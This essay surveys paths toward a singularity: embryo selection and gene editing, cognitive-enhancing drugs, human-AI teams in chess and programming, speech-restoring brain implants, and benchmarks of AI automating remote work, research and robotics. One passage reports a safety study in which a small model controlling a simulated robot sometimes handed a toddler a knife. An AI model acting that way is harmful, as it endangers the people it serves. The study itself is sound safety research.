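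Gene editing could give a child variants that neither parent carries. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. He had targeted a single gene, hoping to protect the girls from HIV, and left them with a mix of edited and unedited cells. Raising intelligence would take far more edits. If each edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of ten points would require fifty edits, all correct and in every cell. Editing also requires knowing which variant causes the effect, whereas embryo selection can rely on a neighbouring variant that is usually inherited with it. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, quoted in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, thinks that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". He considers making eggs from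 stem cells a priority instead.

### What drugs do for healthy people

Drugs avoid most of these problems, since an adult can take one today and stop tomorrow, but their effects are small. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled placebo-controlled experiments on single doses. Methylphenidate, a stimulant prescribed for attention disorders under names such as Ritalin, improved overall performance by 0.21 standard deviations. Its largest effects, a little over 0.4, were on recall and sustained attention. Modafinil, which keeps people with sleep disorders awake, improved overall performance by 0.12, and the stimulant d-amphetamine had no reliable effect. On an IQ scale, 0.21 standard deviations would be about 3 points, although the experiments mostly used narrow tests of memory and attention, and the effect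 wears off within hours.

Drugs that improve attention don't necessarily improve thinking. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy adults methylphenidate, modafinil, d-amphetamine and a placebo on separate occasions. Participants had to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit, a problem that quickly gets harder as items are added. On the drugs they tried harder and made more moves, but their choices were worse on average, and those who had done well on the placebo tended to decline the most. This fits a common account of stimulants, in which attention is best at a moderate level of brain chemicals such as dopamine, so people already near that level have little to gain.

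If a simple chemical change could make the brain far more intelligent without drawbacks, natural selection would probably have produced it already. A much better drug still isn't impossible. The most promising changes are those with drawbacks that no longer matter, such as a greater need for food.

### Objections and law

Embryo selection attracts far more opposition than drugs do. In *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (December 2025), the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should not offer polygenic screening, even against disease, because nobody had proved that it helps. It added that choosing for intelligence is outside reproductive medicine. It also warned that parents might go through extra rounds of IVF, with their medical risks, in pursuit of a better score, and that selecting for one trait may change another because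 one gene can affect several.

The history of eugenics also affects this debate. In the twentieth century, governments forcibly sterilised people to "improve" the population. Defenders of genetic selection reply that the wrong lay in the coercion, and that parents who choose freely do nothing wrong. In *A not so new eugenics*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow doubts that this distinction holds. Some defenders argue that parents ought to have the child with the best prospects. If that is a real duty, Sparrow argues, then parents who decline are doing something wrong, and it is hard to explain why society should leave the choice to them. His objection is strong against the claim that parents have a duty to select, but weaker if selection is only permitted.

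UC Davis Letters and Science Magazine cites reports of parents paying up to $50,000 for these services, which raises the fear that rich families will buy a hereditary advantage. The usual replies are that prices fall and that governments could pay, as some do for IVF. Today's gain of a few points is also small compared with the advantages that wealth already buys, though that would no longer be true if stronger methods worked.

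Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, objects that screening companies push parents to make their children compete from the first moments of life. If every child gained seven IQ points, none would have a better chance of getting into a famous university. The advantages of height are relative in this way, but those of intelligence are only partly so, because other people benefit when someone discovers a vaccine. ASRM also worries about the child's right to an open future, since parents might steer a child according to its score. Higher intelligence would widen most children's options, but it would not protect them from pressure by parents who had paid for a highly intelligent child.

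Selection and editing also raise different problems. A badly edited child has been harmed and may pass the error on to descendants, whereas a selected child can hardly complain about its parents' choice, because it would not exist if they had chosen differently. People who believe that embryos have a right to life may still consider selection worse, because it means discarding the embryos not chosen. Defenders reply that ordinary IVF discards embryos anyway. De Araujo, in *The Ethics of Genetic Cognitive Enhancement*, correctly expected selection to reach the market before editing.

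Laws on selecting and editing embryos vary widely. Britain permits embryo tests only for serious conditions that its regulator has approved, so clinics there may not select for IQ. The United States has no federal ban on selecting for IQ, and Waters, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening*, call federal oversight "fragmented and inadequate". Many countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and the US Congress has barred regulators from considering applications to do so. Public opinion may change more easily than the law. In surveys cited by *Iterated embryo selection*, between 13% and 28% of people approved of screening for intelligence, but approval of IVF was also low before the first IVF baby was born in 1978 and rose sharply afterwards.

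### The generation delay

An embryo selected at the end of 2026 would need some 20 to 25 years to become a working scientist. That would be between about 2047 and 2052, after Kurzweil's date for the singularity and long after 2030, the end of Vinge's range. Money and better genetic scores cannot shorten the wait, because most of it is the time a child takes to grow up.

Repeated selection shortens the time needed to breed several generations, but the resulting children still take as long to grow up. If the first birth from a laboratory-grown egg came in 2036, and five further rounds took six months each, the children would start doing research in about 2060 at the earliest. This assumes somebody would attempt five rounds in a row without first waiting to see whether children born after one round were healthy.

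The delay also weakens any feedback loop. Enhanced scientists could in principle find better ways to enhance the next generation, much as Good's machines would design better machines. But each human generation takes a quarter of a century, while an AI company can train a new model in months. Embryo selection comes too late for adults who hope to take part in the singularity, and the drugs available in 2026 raise IQ by about three points for an afternoon. Implants and software tools, by contrast, can work with adult brains.

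## Extending human thinking with AI tools and brain implants

Some futurists expect living adults to keep pace with intelligent machines by using them to extend their own thinking. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed an early version of this idea in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He wanted to couple people and computers so tightly that the partnership would think as no human brain ever had. When he tracked his own working day, he found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as finding data and plotting graphs. Once the graphs were finished, he needed only seconds to see the answer, so he wanted the computer to do the preparation.

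The engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory later built the first computer mouse, generalised the idea in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He treated a person and that person's language, tools, methods and training as a single system, and engineers could make it better at solving problems by improving any part. To show how much tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick, which made writing slow and clumsy. He argued that people who had only such pencils would have organised their thoughts and societies differently. He also wanted researchers to use each improved tool to design the next, a feedback loop like Good's but with people still involved.

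Licklider thought that machines would eventually do most of this thinking without a human partner. He used an Air Force estimate of when that might happen to predict about 15 years of symbiosis, but added that it might be 10 or 500. Kurzweil expects the partnership to last because computers will connect directly to the brain. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he forecast that in the 2030s microscopic robots, or nanobots, would enter the brain through its smallest blood vessels. They would connect the neocortex, the folded outer layer that handles language and planning, to computers in the cloud. He expects this to have expanded human intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

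### When a human partner helps

A person with an AI tool can outperform an unaided person and still do worse than the AI would have done alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. These yielded 370 effect sizes, according to MIT Sloan. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in tasks that required a decision, and results were better when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image.

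The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so their AI systems are long out of date, but the reasons for success and failure still apply. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People who were good at identifying birds could tell when to ignore the AI, but those who could barely recognise a fake review couldn't, and overruled it too often.

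A human partner improves a machine's decisions if the human's corrections are right more often than wrong. The person can be less accurate than the machine overall, provided the two make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups mixing people and AI models diagnosed patients more accurately than groups of only people or only models, because the errors of people and machines tended to cancel out. The finding is based on more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written patient cases.

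In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. Teams of a human and a computer became known as centaurs. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were good at deciding which program to trust and which positions to examine more deeply. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method could beat a strong computer.

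Chess programs kept improving while human players did not, and the best programs now have ratings above 3,500, while no human has reached 2,900. If the two scales match, a gap of 600 points means the human would score 1 / (1 + 10^(600/400)), or about 3% of the available points. A player that much weaker will seldom find a real mistake in the program's choice, so most of the human's corrections make the move worse. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and take days over a move, nearly all games between leading players now end in draws. A human partner added strength for roughly a decade after Deep Blue's victory but now adds close to none.

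### Programmers with and without AI

Programming is the best-studied case of skilled people using current AI, and it matters for the singularity because AI research consists largely of programming. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, recruited 16 experienced developers to work on their own open-source projects. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed it had sped them up by about 20%.

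In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with better tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, and METR considers them unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they did not want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The experiment therefore missed the tasks where AI helped most, so the true time saving was probably larger.

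Asking people how much AI helps them avoids this problem, but they may misjudge the effect. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes it easy to do things that were hardly worth doing, such as building an interactive display for data that a simple chart would have covered. METR's own staff, who knew how badly the developers of 2025 had misjudged their speed, reported the smallest gains of any group.

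Firms gain less from AI than individual programmers do. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. Coding became more productive, but output rose less, partly because colleagues still had to review the code that AI agents produced. Reviews took longer and more often led to revisions. If half of a job is writing code and half is checking it, making the writing ten times faster cuts the total time only to 55%, and even instant writing would cut it only to 50%.

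Better models still make people faster. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models, and were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The experiment had no group without AI. More importantly for the comparison with chess, the headline result does not separate the humans' contribution from the models', so a pair could improve every year even as the human's share of the work shrinks.

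### Losing the skill to check

Tools can also weaken the abilities that make a human partner useful. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of examinations before it was introduced and 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

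Experiments on learning are more conclusive. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI help scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it, and the help did not make them reliably faster.

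In both experiments people failed to acquire a skill, rather than losing one they already had. There is little evidence that experienced programmers lose their skills. The forum post *cyborg evals* argues that an engineer working without AI today would be much slower than one was before language models existed, but it doesn't measure this. People gave up mental arithmetic for calculators without much harm, and giving up programming by hand may also do little harm. The loss is more serious if the person's remaining job is to catch the machine's mistakes, because that requires the skill they no longer practise.

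### From electrode to speech

A brain-computer interface connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. The most successful ones read from the motor cortex, the strip of the brain that controls movement. In people with paralysis, this area often still works, but its signals no longer reach the muscles.

When a neuron fires, the voltage around it changes for about a thousandth of a second. An electrode within roughly a tenth of a millimetre can detect the change. The implant amplifies the signal and counts the pulses at each electrode in short windows, often 20 milliseconds long. At that rate, 256 electrodes produce 50 lists of 256 numbers every second. A decoder, usually a neural network, must learn to interpret these numbers. To train it, researchers show the user a sentence, ask them to try to say it, and record the resulting activity. The decoder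 gradually learns which patterns go with which of the roughly 40 sounds of English.

The decoder estimates how probable each sound is at each moment. A language model then chooses the words that best fit both the sounds and the context, much as a listener does on a bad telephone line. The words appear on a screen or are spoken by a synthetic voice. Because electrodes shift slightly and neurons die, the decoder needs regular retraining. The system detects attempts to move the lips, tongue and larynx and computes the speech those movements would have produced; it does not read ideas.

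Four research teams have published some of the fastest results: Willett and colleagues at Stanford, Metzger and colleagues at UC San Francisco, Card and colleagues at UC Davis, and Jude and colleagues in Boston.

| What the user attempts | Team | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 1,024-word vocabulary | Metzger, 2023 | 78 | 25% |
| Speech, 125,000-word vocabulary | Willett, 2023 | 62 | 24% |
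| Speech, at home | Card, 2025 | 56 | about 1% in tests |
| Typing on a standard keyboard | Jude, 2026 | 22 | 1.6% |

People normally speak at around 150 words per minute. Casey Harrell, the user in the third row of the table, has the nerve disease ALS. Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026) reports that he can now talk through his implant for twelve hours at a stretch. His case shows more than the laboratory records do because he uses the device in daily life and chooses what to say.

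### Who has an implant

Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, has the most users among the companies best known for trying to sell implants. Its device, which is still experimental, has about a thousand electrodes on flexible threads that a robot sews into the brain. More than 30 people had taken part in its studies by November 2026, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. That month the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company to start a pivotal trial, which tests whether a device is safe and effective enough to sell.

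Synchron's brain implant, the Stentrode, is a mesh tube carrying electrodes that surgeons can insert without opening the skull. They push it up through the jugular vein into a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. In June 2026, Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) reported that the company was preparing a pivotal trial for that year. But on 12 November the company paused enrolment in a trial of its second-generation device because of problems with the lead that connects the electrodes to the electronics. Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) reports that the company had found no danger to patients and that the FDA had not asked for the pause. Ten people have received the first-generation device, and one has used it for more than five years.

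Merge Labs, which Sam Altman helped found, has made the least progress. When it launched in January 2026 with about $250 million, it had not put a device in anyone. It planned to connect with neurons using molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes.

All these users have paralysis or a similar illness, and the balance of risks would be quite different for a healthy person who wanted to think faster. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviews the complications so far, which include wound problems and neurological harm around the time of surgery. The groups are small, some studies count the same people twice, and long-term follow-up is incomplete. Tu concludes that no type of implant can yet be considered generally safe. Someone who depends on an implant to speak loses that ability again if the device fails or its maker closes.

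### Ten bits a second

Musk founded Neuralink to do more than treat paralysis. In *The Merge*, Vance profiles Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive the company's implant, and describes Musk's belief that humans and machines will become one. Musk's argument concerns bandwidth, the amount of information a channel can carry each second. In his view, people think faster than they can type or speak, and a direct link from brain to computer would remove this bottleneck and let them keep up with AI.

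Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, tested the assumption behind this by estimating how much information, in bits, human behaviour conveys. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and ten bits settle a choice among 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A skilled typist produces 120 words per minute, which at five characters a word is ten keystrokes per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist conveys about ten bits per second. As Meister explained in The Transmitter, a typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

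By the same conversion, ordinary conversation carries about 12 bits per second and the fastest speech implant in the table about 6. Arbaugh reached 8 bits per second with his implant in a test of clicking squares in a grid, while Neuralink's engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. Implants are approaching the speed of speech and hand movement, but nothing so far suggests that they will become much faster than either.

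Typing alone could not settle the question, since the fingers might be the limit, but Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks in which movement hardly matters. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes log₂(4.3 × 10¹⁹), or 65 bits. A world-record holder memorised the cube in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 12 bits per second, without having to move or speak. If slow muscles were the limit, memorising the cube should have been far faster than typing. The eyes and other senses deliver about a billion bits per second, a hundred million times more than people act on.

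Even Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, writes that limits on the speed of conscious thought "seem to upend" stories of transcendence that assume people lack bandwidth for input and output. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that nature appears to have built a speed limit into conscious thought, which "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass".

Critics reply that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) quotes the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, who called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Paradromics roughly calculates that if 14 groups of joints can each take 10 positions and change ten times per second, describing a person's posture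 takes 14 × log₂(10) × 10, or about 465 bits per second.

That figure overstates how much the brain decides, because joints do not move independently. When someone walks, for example, the movement of one knee is easy to predict from the other. But Sauerbrei's point is sound, and an implant that controlled a robot body might well need hundreds of bits per second. This doesn't support Musk's argument, which concerns thoughts, plans and words, the conscious tasks to which the low estimate applies.

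A better objection is that every measurement so far comes from some observable task. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that a faster inner stream of meanings might exist and that its size is an open question. He doubts that reading it out would help much, because bandwidth can refer to three quantities: how much signal an interface records, how many brain states a computer can tell apart in that signal, and how much the user actually means to express. Adding electrodes directly increases the first. The last depends on the person, who has to choose among half-formed words and suppressed impulses before any of them counts as a statement. Huxiu's figure of 233 hertz for the bandwidth of Synchron's device is of the first kind, since it is the range of electrical frequencies the device picks up and doesn't indicate words per minute.

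### Restored speech and better reasoning

There is strong evidence that implants can restore a lost function. Arbaugh can move a cursor and Harrell can talk. Implants have also made communication faster, but only for people whose illness had made it very slow. No implant user has communicated faster than a healthy person speaks, and Zheng and Meister's estimates suggest that the possible gain is small.

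Nobody has shown that an implant improves reasoning, and the nearest result concerns memory. In 2018 Hampson and colleagues studied epilepsy patients who already had electrodes for medical reasons. They recorded the brain activity that accompanied successful remembering, then stimulated the same area with a similar pattern. The patients' recall of pictures improved by about a third, but many of them already had poor memories, and remembering a picture is very different from solving a problem. Synchron has connected its implant to OpenAI's models, but this gives the user the same help that anyone else can get from a chatbot on a phone.

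Faster communication would not itself improve reasoning. Einstein's E = mc² takes only a few dozen bits to write down, so writing faster would not have helped him find it sooner. Skills would also be hard to transfer. Jiang points out that a pattern of activity copied from a pianist's brain would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes, which differ from the pianist's.

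Kurzweil's proposal partly escapes these objections, because his nanobots would add thinking capacity, not just a faster channel. But they would have to work with far more of the brain than any implant does. The neocortex has about 16 billion neurons, and Neuralink's implant has about a thousand electrodes. Reaching even 1% of those neurons would take about 160,000 times as many connections, or 17 doublings. In 2011 Stevenson and Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years. At that pace, 17 doublings would take about 120 years. The Stentrode is the nearest existing device to one that reaches the brain through the bloodstream. It sits in a large vein and picks up signals through the vessel wall, and it has had trouble with its lead.

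Kurzweil can answer that AI will speed up the engineering, and it may. But people would then connect their brains to the cloud only after the machines they had hoped to keep up with already existed. After a millionfold expansion, the biological brain would also do only about a millionth of the thinking. In chess, a human partner stopped being useful long before the machine was a million times better.

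## How much human work machines can do

Full automation means that machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people. News about progress towards it often does not distinguish between four achievements: a machine can do a task, it can do a whole job, it costs less than a person, and it has replaced people.

Radiology shows that software can do one task in a job well without replacing the people who do the job. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because software would soon read scans better than they did. Software now reads many kinds of scan well, but radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors and take tissue samples. American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025.

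Workers can keep a job for decades after a machine is able to do it. Push-button lifts that needed no operator existed early in the twentieth century, but many buildings kept their operators into the 1950s, partly because passengers did not trust a lift without one. The economist James Bessen examined the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census and found that only one, lift operator, had since disappeared mainly because of automation. In the other occupations, machines took over tasks, often a great many, and people did the rest.

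### The Remote Labor Index

Most tests of AI use short, tidy tasks. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) measured how often an AI agent could complete an entire paid project. They bought past projects from freelancers on Upwork and added some from elsewhere, for a total of 240, including architectural drawings, video games, product designs and data analysis. Each project consists of the brief, the files needed for the work, and the professional's finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest had taken over 100 hours and cost more than $10,000.

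The agent receives the same brief and files as the professional. Three people then compare the two results and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%, or six projects.

Many of the failures were crude. Agents submitted eight seconds of video instead of the eight minutes requested, or floor plans that did not match the client's sketch. The evaluators judged 46% of the work poor in quality and 36% incomplete, and found corrupted files in 18%. Agents were especially bad at checking their own work when that meant looking at a building from several angles or playing a game they had just written.

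By November 2026 the best rate was 41.3%, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports for the model of that name at high effort. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21%.

A machine that fails more often than it succeeds can still save money. A client can try the AI first, check the result, and hire a person if it isn't good enough. This saves money when the attempt and the check together cost less than the success rate multiplied by the person's price. For a $200 project, that limit was $5 in October 2025 and is about $83 now. Checking alone could easily have used up the $5. Mazeika and colleagues' evaluators took 11 minutes on average, and they had a professional's version for comparison, which a client would not have.

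The calculation assumes that the agent is as likely to succeed on a $200 project as on any other. That probably wasn't true in 2025, when Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of the work by value. Its six projects were worth $1,720 out of about $144,000. If Fable 5.2 also does better on cheaper projects, its 41% of projects would be worth less than 41% of the total value.

The index also covers only part of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. They also left out work whose results take months to appear, and back-end programming, which evaluators can't easily judge in a web browser. Leaving out back-end programming may make the index too pessimistic, since AI is good at programming. The other omissions make it too optimistic. So do the briefs, which contain all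 the information needed to do the work, because in most jobs finding out what the boss or the customer wants takes up a good part of the week.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

AI research is the work that matters most for the singularity, because machines that could do all of it would complete Good's loop, in which machines design better machines. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most direct figures. In October 2026, the company's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them without human intervention, up from 23% in March. Task lengths are measured by how long a person would take. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

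Agents succeeded at 46% of three-hour tasks and 35% of six-hour tasks. If a six-hour task were two three-hour tasks in a row, and a mistake in either ruined the whole, they would have succeeded at only 21% (0.46 × 0.46) of the longer tasks. Either agents fix some of their own mistakes, or researchers are more selective about which long tasks they hand over. Success also varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

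These percentages describe delegated tasks, and people decide what to delegate. The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so researchers may have become better at picking suitable tasks while the agents improved. The figures exclude work that nobody delegates, such as deciding which question is worth a month of computing time. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI criticised the agents' judgement on such matters. When OpenAI asked about certain ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the researchers credited them to people, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

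The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which would come to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI is evidently giving agents to highly paid staff, not using them to save on wages. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would in theory have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. That answer is better evidence of how much researchers value the agents than of whether a smaller team could have managed.

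Anthropic, using a different measure, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, compared with under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Neither company's figure shows that AI research has sped up. METR looked at results instead and found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, but it had no comparison group, and more money or better ideas could have produced the same increase.

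### Why laundry is harder than chess

In *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec observed that computers could reach adult level at draughts or on an intelligence test fairly easily, but nobody could give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. The idea that tasks easy for people can be hard for machines, and the reverse, became known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing, walking and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made those skills so good that people use them without noticing. Abstract reasoning is recent and feels difficult because natural selection has had little time to improve it, but it may not require much computation. Zheng and Meister's low estimate of the speed of deliberate thought fits this account.

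A second explanation is that robots lack training data. Language models learned from the huge amount of text on the internet, but there is no comparable record of physical skills, such as how hard to squeeze a wet plate. If physical skill needs enormous computation, robots will stay behind for a long time. If robots mainly lack examples, companies can collect more, or models may learn enough about objects from text and pictures to need fewer.

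Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. On each of ten tasks, each model had five practice runs, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then made ten attempts in rooms it had not seen. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 61 successes in 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

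The pattern Moravec described is not visible in the overall score. The table compares some of the test's results with those of real robots. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the figures for light bulbs and the dustpan.

| Task | System | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Play a tune on a toy piano (simulated) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |
| Add a number on an abacus (simulated) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |
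| Put a dish in a dishwasher (simulated) | All models tested | 6% |
| Put the laundry in a washing machine (simulated) | All models tested | 0% |
| Unscrew a light bulb | Gemini Robotics 2 | 92% |
| Screw in a light bulb | Gemini Robotics 2 | 36% |
| Use a dustpan | Gemini Robotics 2 | 32% |
| Sort car parts in a factory | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 96% |

No model got any laundry into the machine. Piano keys and abacus beads stay where they are and move in one direction, whereas cloth changes shape whenever the robot touches it. Unscrewing a bulb is probably easier than screwing one in because the bulb starts aligned with its socket.

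A machine can recognise an object without knowing how to hold it. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes an October 2026 contest in simulation between four language models and programs built for robots. The language models were better at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised program at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. In one case, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the researchers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot without trouble.

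That ranking was out of date within weeks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) placed two language models above every specialised program in late November. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, still found that robots were slow and that most tasks on real robots remained unsolved. The speed of the recent gains nevertheless favours the data explanation, since nobody built these language models for robots.

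### Robots at work

Factories suit robots because engineers can control the lighting, the parts and the people nearby. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the Google DeepMind model in the last row of the table. The model controlled the arms and hands of a humanoid robot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, while a second model kept track of the whole job. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) notes in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that the company did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line was moving. Without those figures, nobody can work out whether the robot would cost less than a worker.

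More details are available from an earlier trial at a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens' Erlangen plant* (2026) reports that a wheeled humanoid moved 60 containers an hour for over eight hours. Siemens gives its success rate as above 90%. At exactly 90%, the robot would fail six times an hour, or 48 times in an eight-hour shift. These failures would hardly matter if the robot could recover by itself, but the factory would still need a worker if someone had to come over every ten minutes.

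Homes are harder for machines to work in, and mistakes there can hurt people. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models in everyday scenarios, first through written descriptions and then by having them control a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the written scenarios. When controlling the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and one of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so this figure does not estimate how often it would happen in a real home. Still, a model's good behaviour in conversation is poor evidence that it can safely control a robot.

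Driving is the physical job in which machines have gone furthest. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But that month California barred them from freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around the highway patrol cars holding back traffic. A human driver would rarely make that mistake, because people can guess why police cars are blocking a road. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides across the country but continued them on city streets.

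Waymo's cars do the whole job of a driver, but only in certain places and on certain types of road. The company's ride numbers do not show that this costs less than employing a driver. Waymo has no driver to pay, but it pays for the sensors, people who clean and charge the cars, and remote staff who advise a car when it gets stuck.

### What payroll records show

Vinge took lasting unemployment as his sign of an approaching singularity. Payroll records are the best place to look for an early form of this unemployment, because they show who has a job each month and don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI.

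In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could in principle do or speed up. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The decline was concentrated where people used AI to do the work rather than to help them with it. Pay barely changed.

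For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average. The records showed no change in their earnings or hours, and ruled out an average effect of more than 1%. Yale's Budget Lab found in 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread.

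These results conflict less than they seem to. If young people in the most exposed jobs make up 2% of the workforce, a 13% fall in their employment would lower total employment by about a quarter of one per cent, which is too little to see in national figures. The Danish survey mostly covered people who already had jobs, and a firm that wants fewer junior staff will usually stop hiring before it dismisses anyone. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini found this pattern in the job histories of workers at 285,000 American firms. At firms that adopted generative AI, junior employment fell because hiring slowed, while senior employment kept growing.

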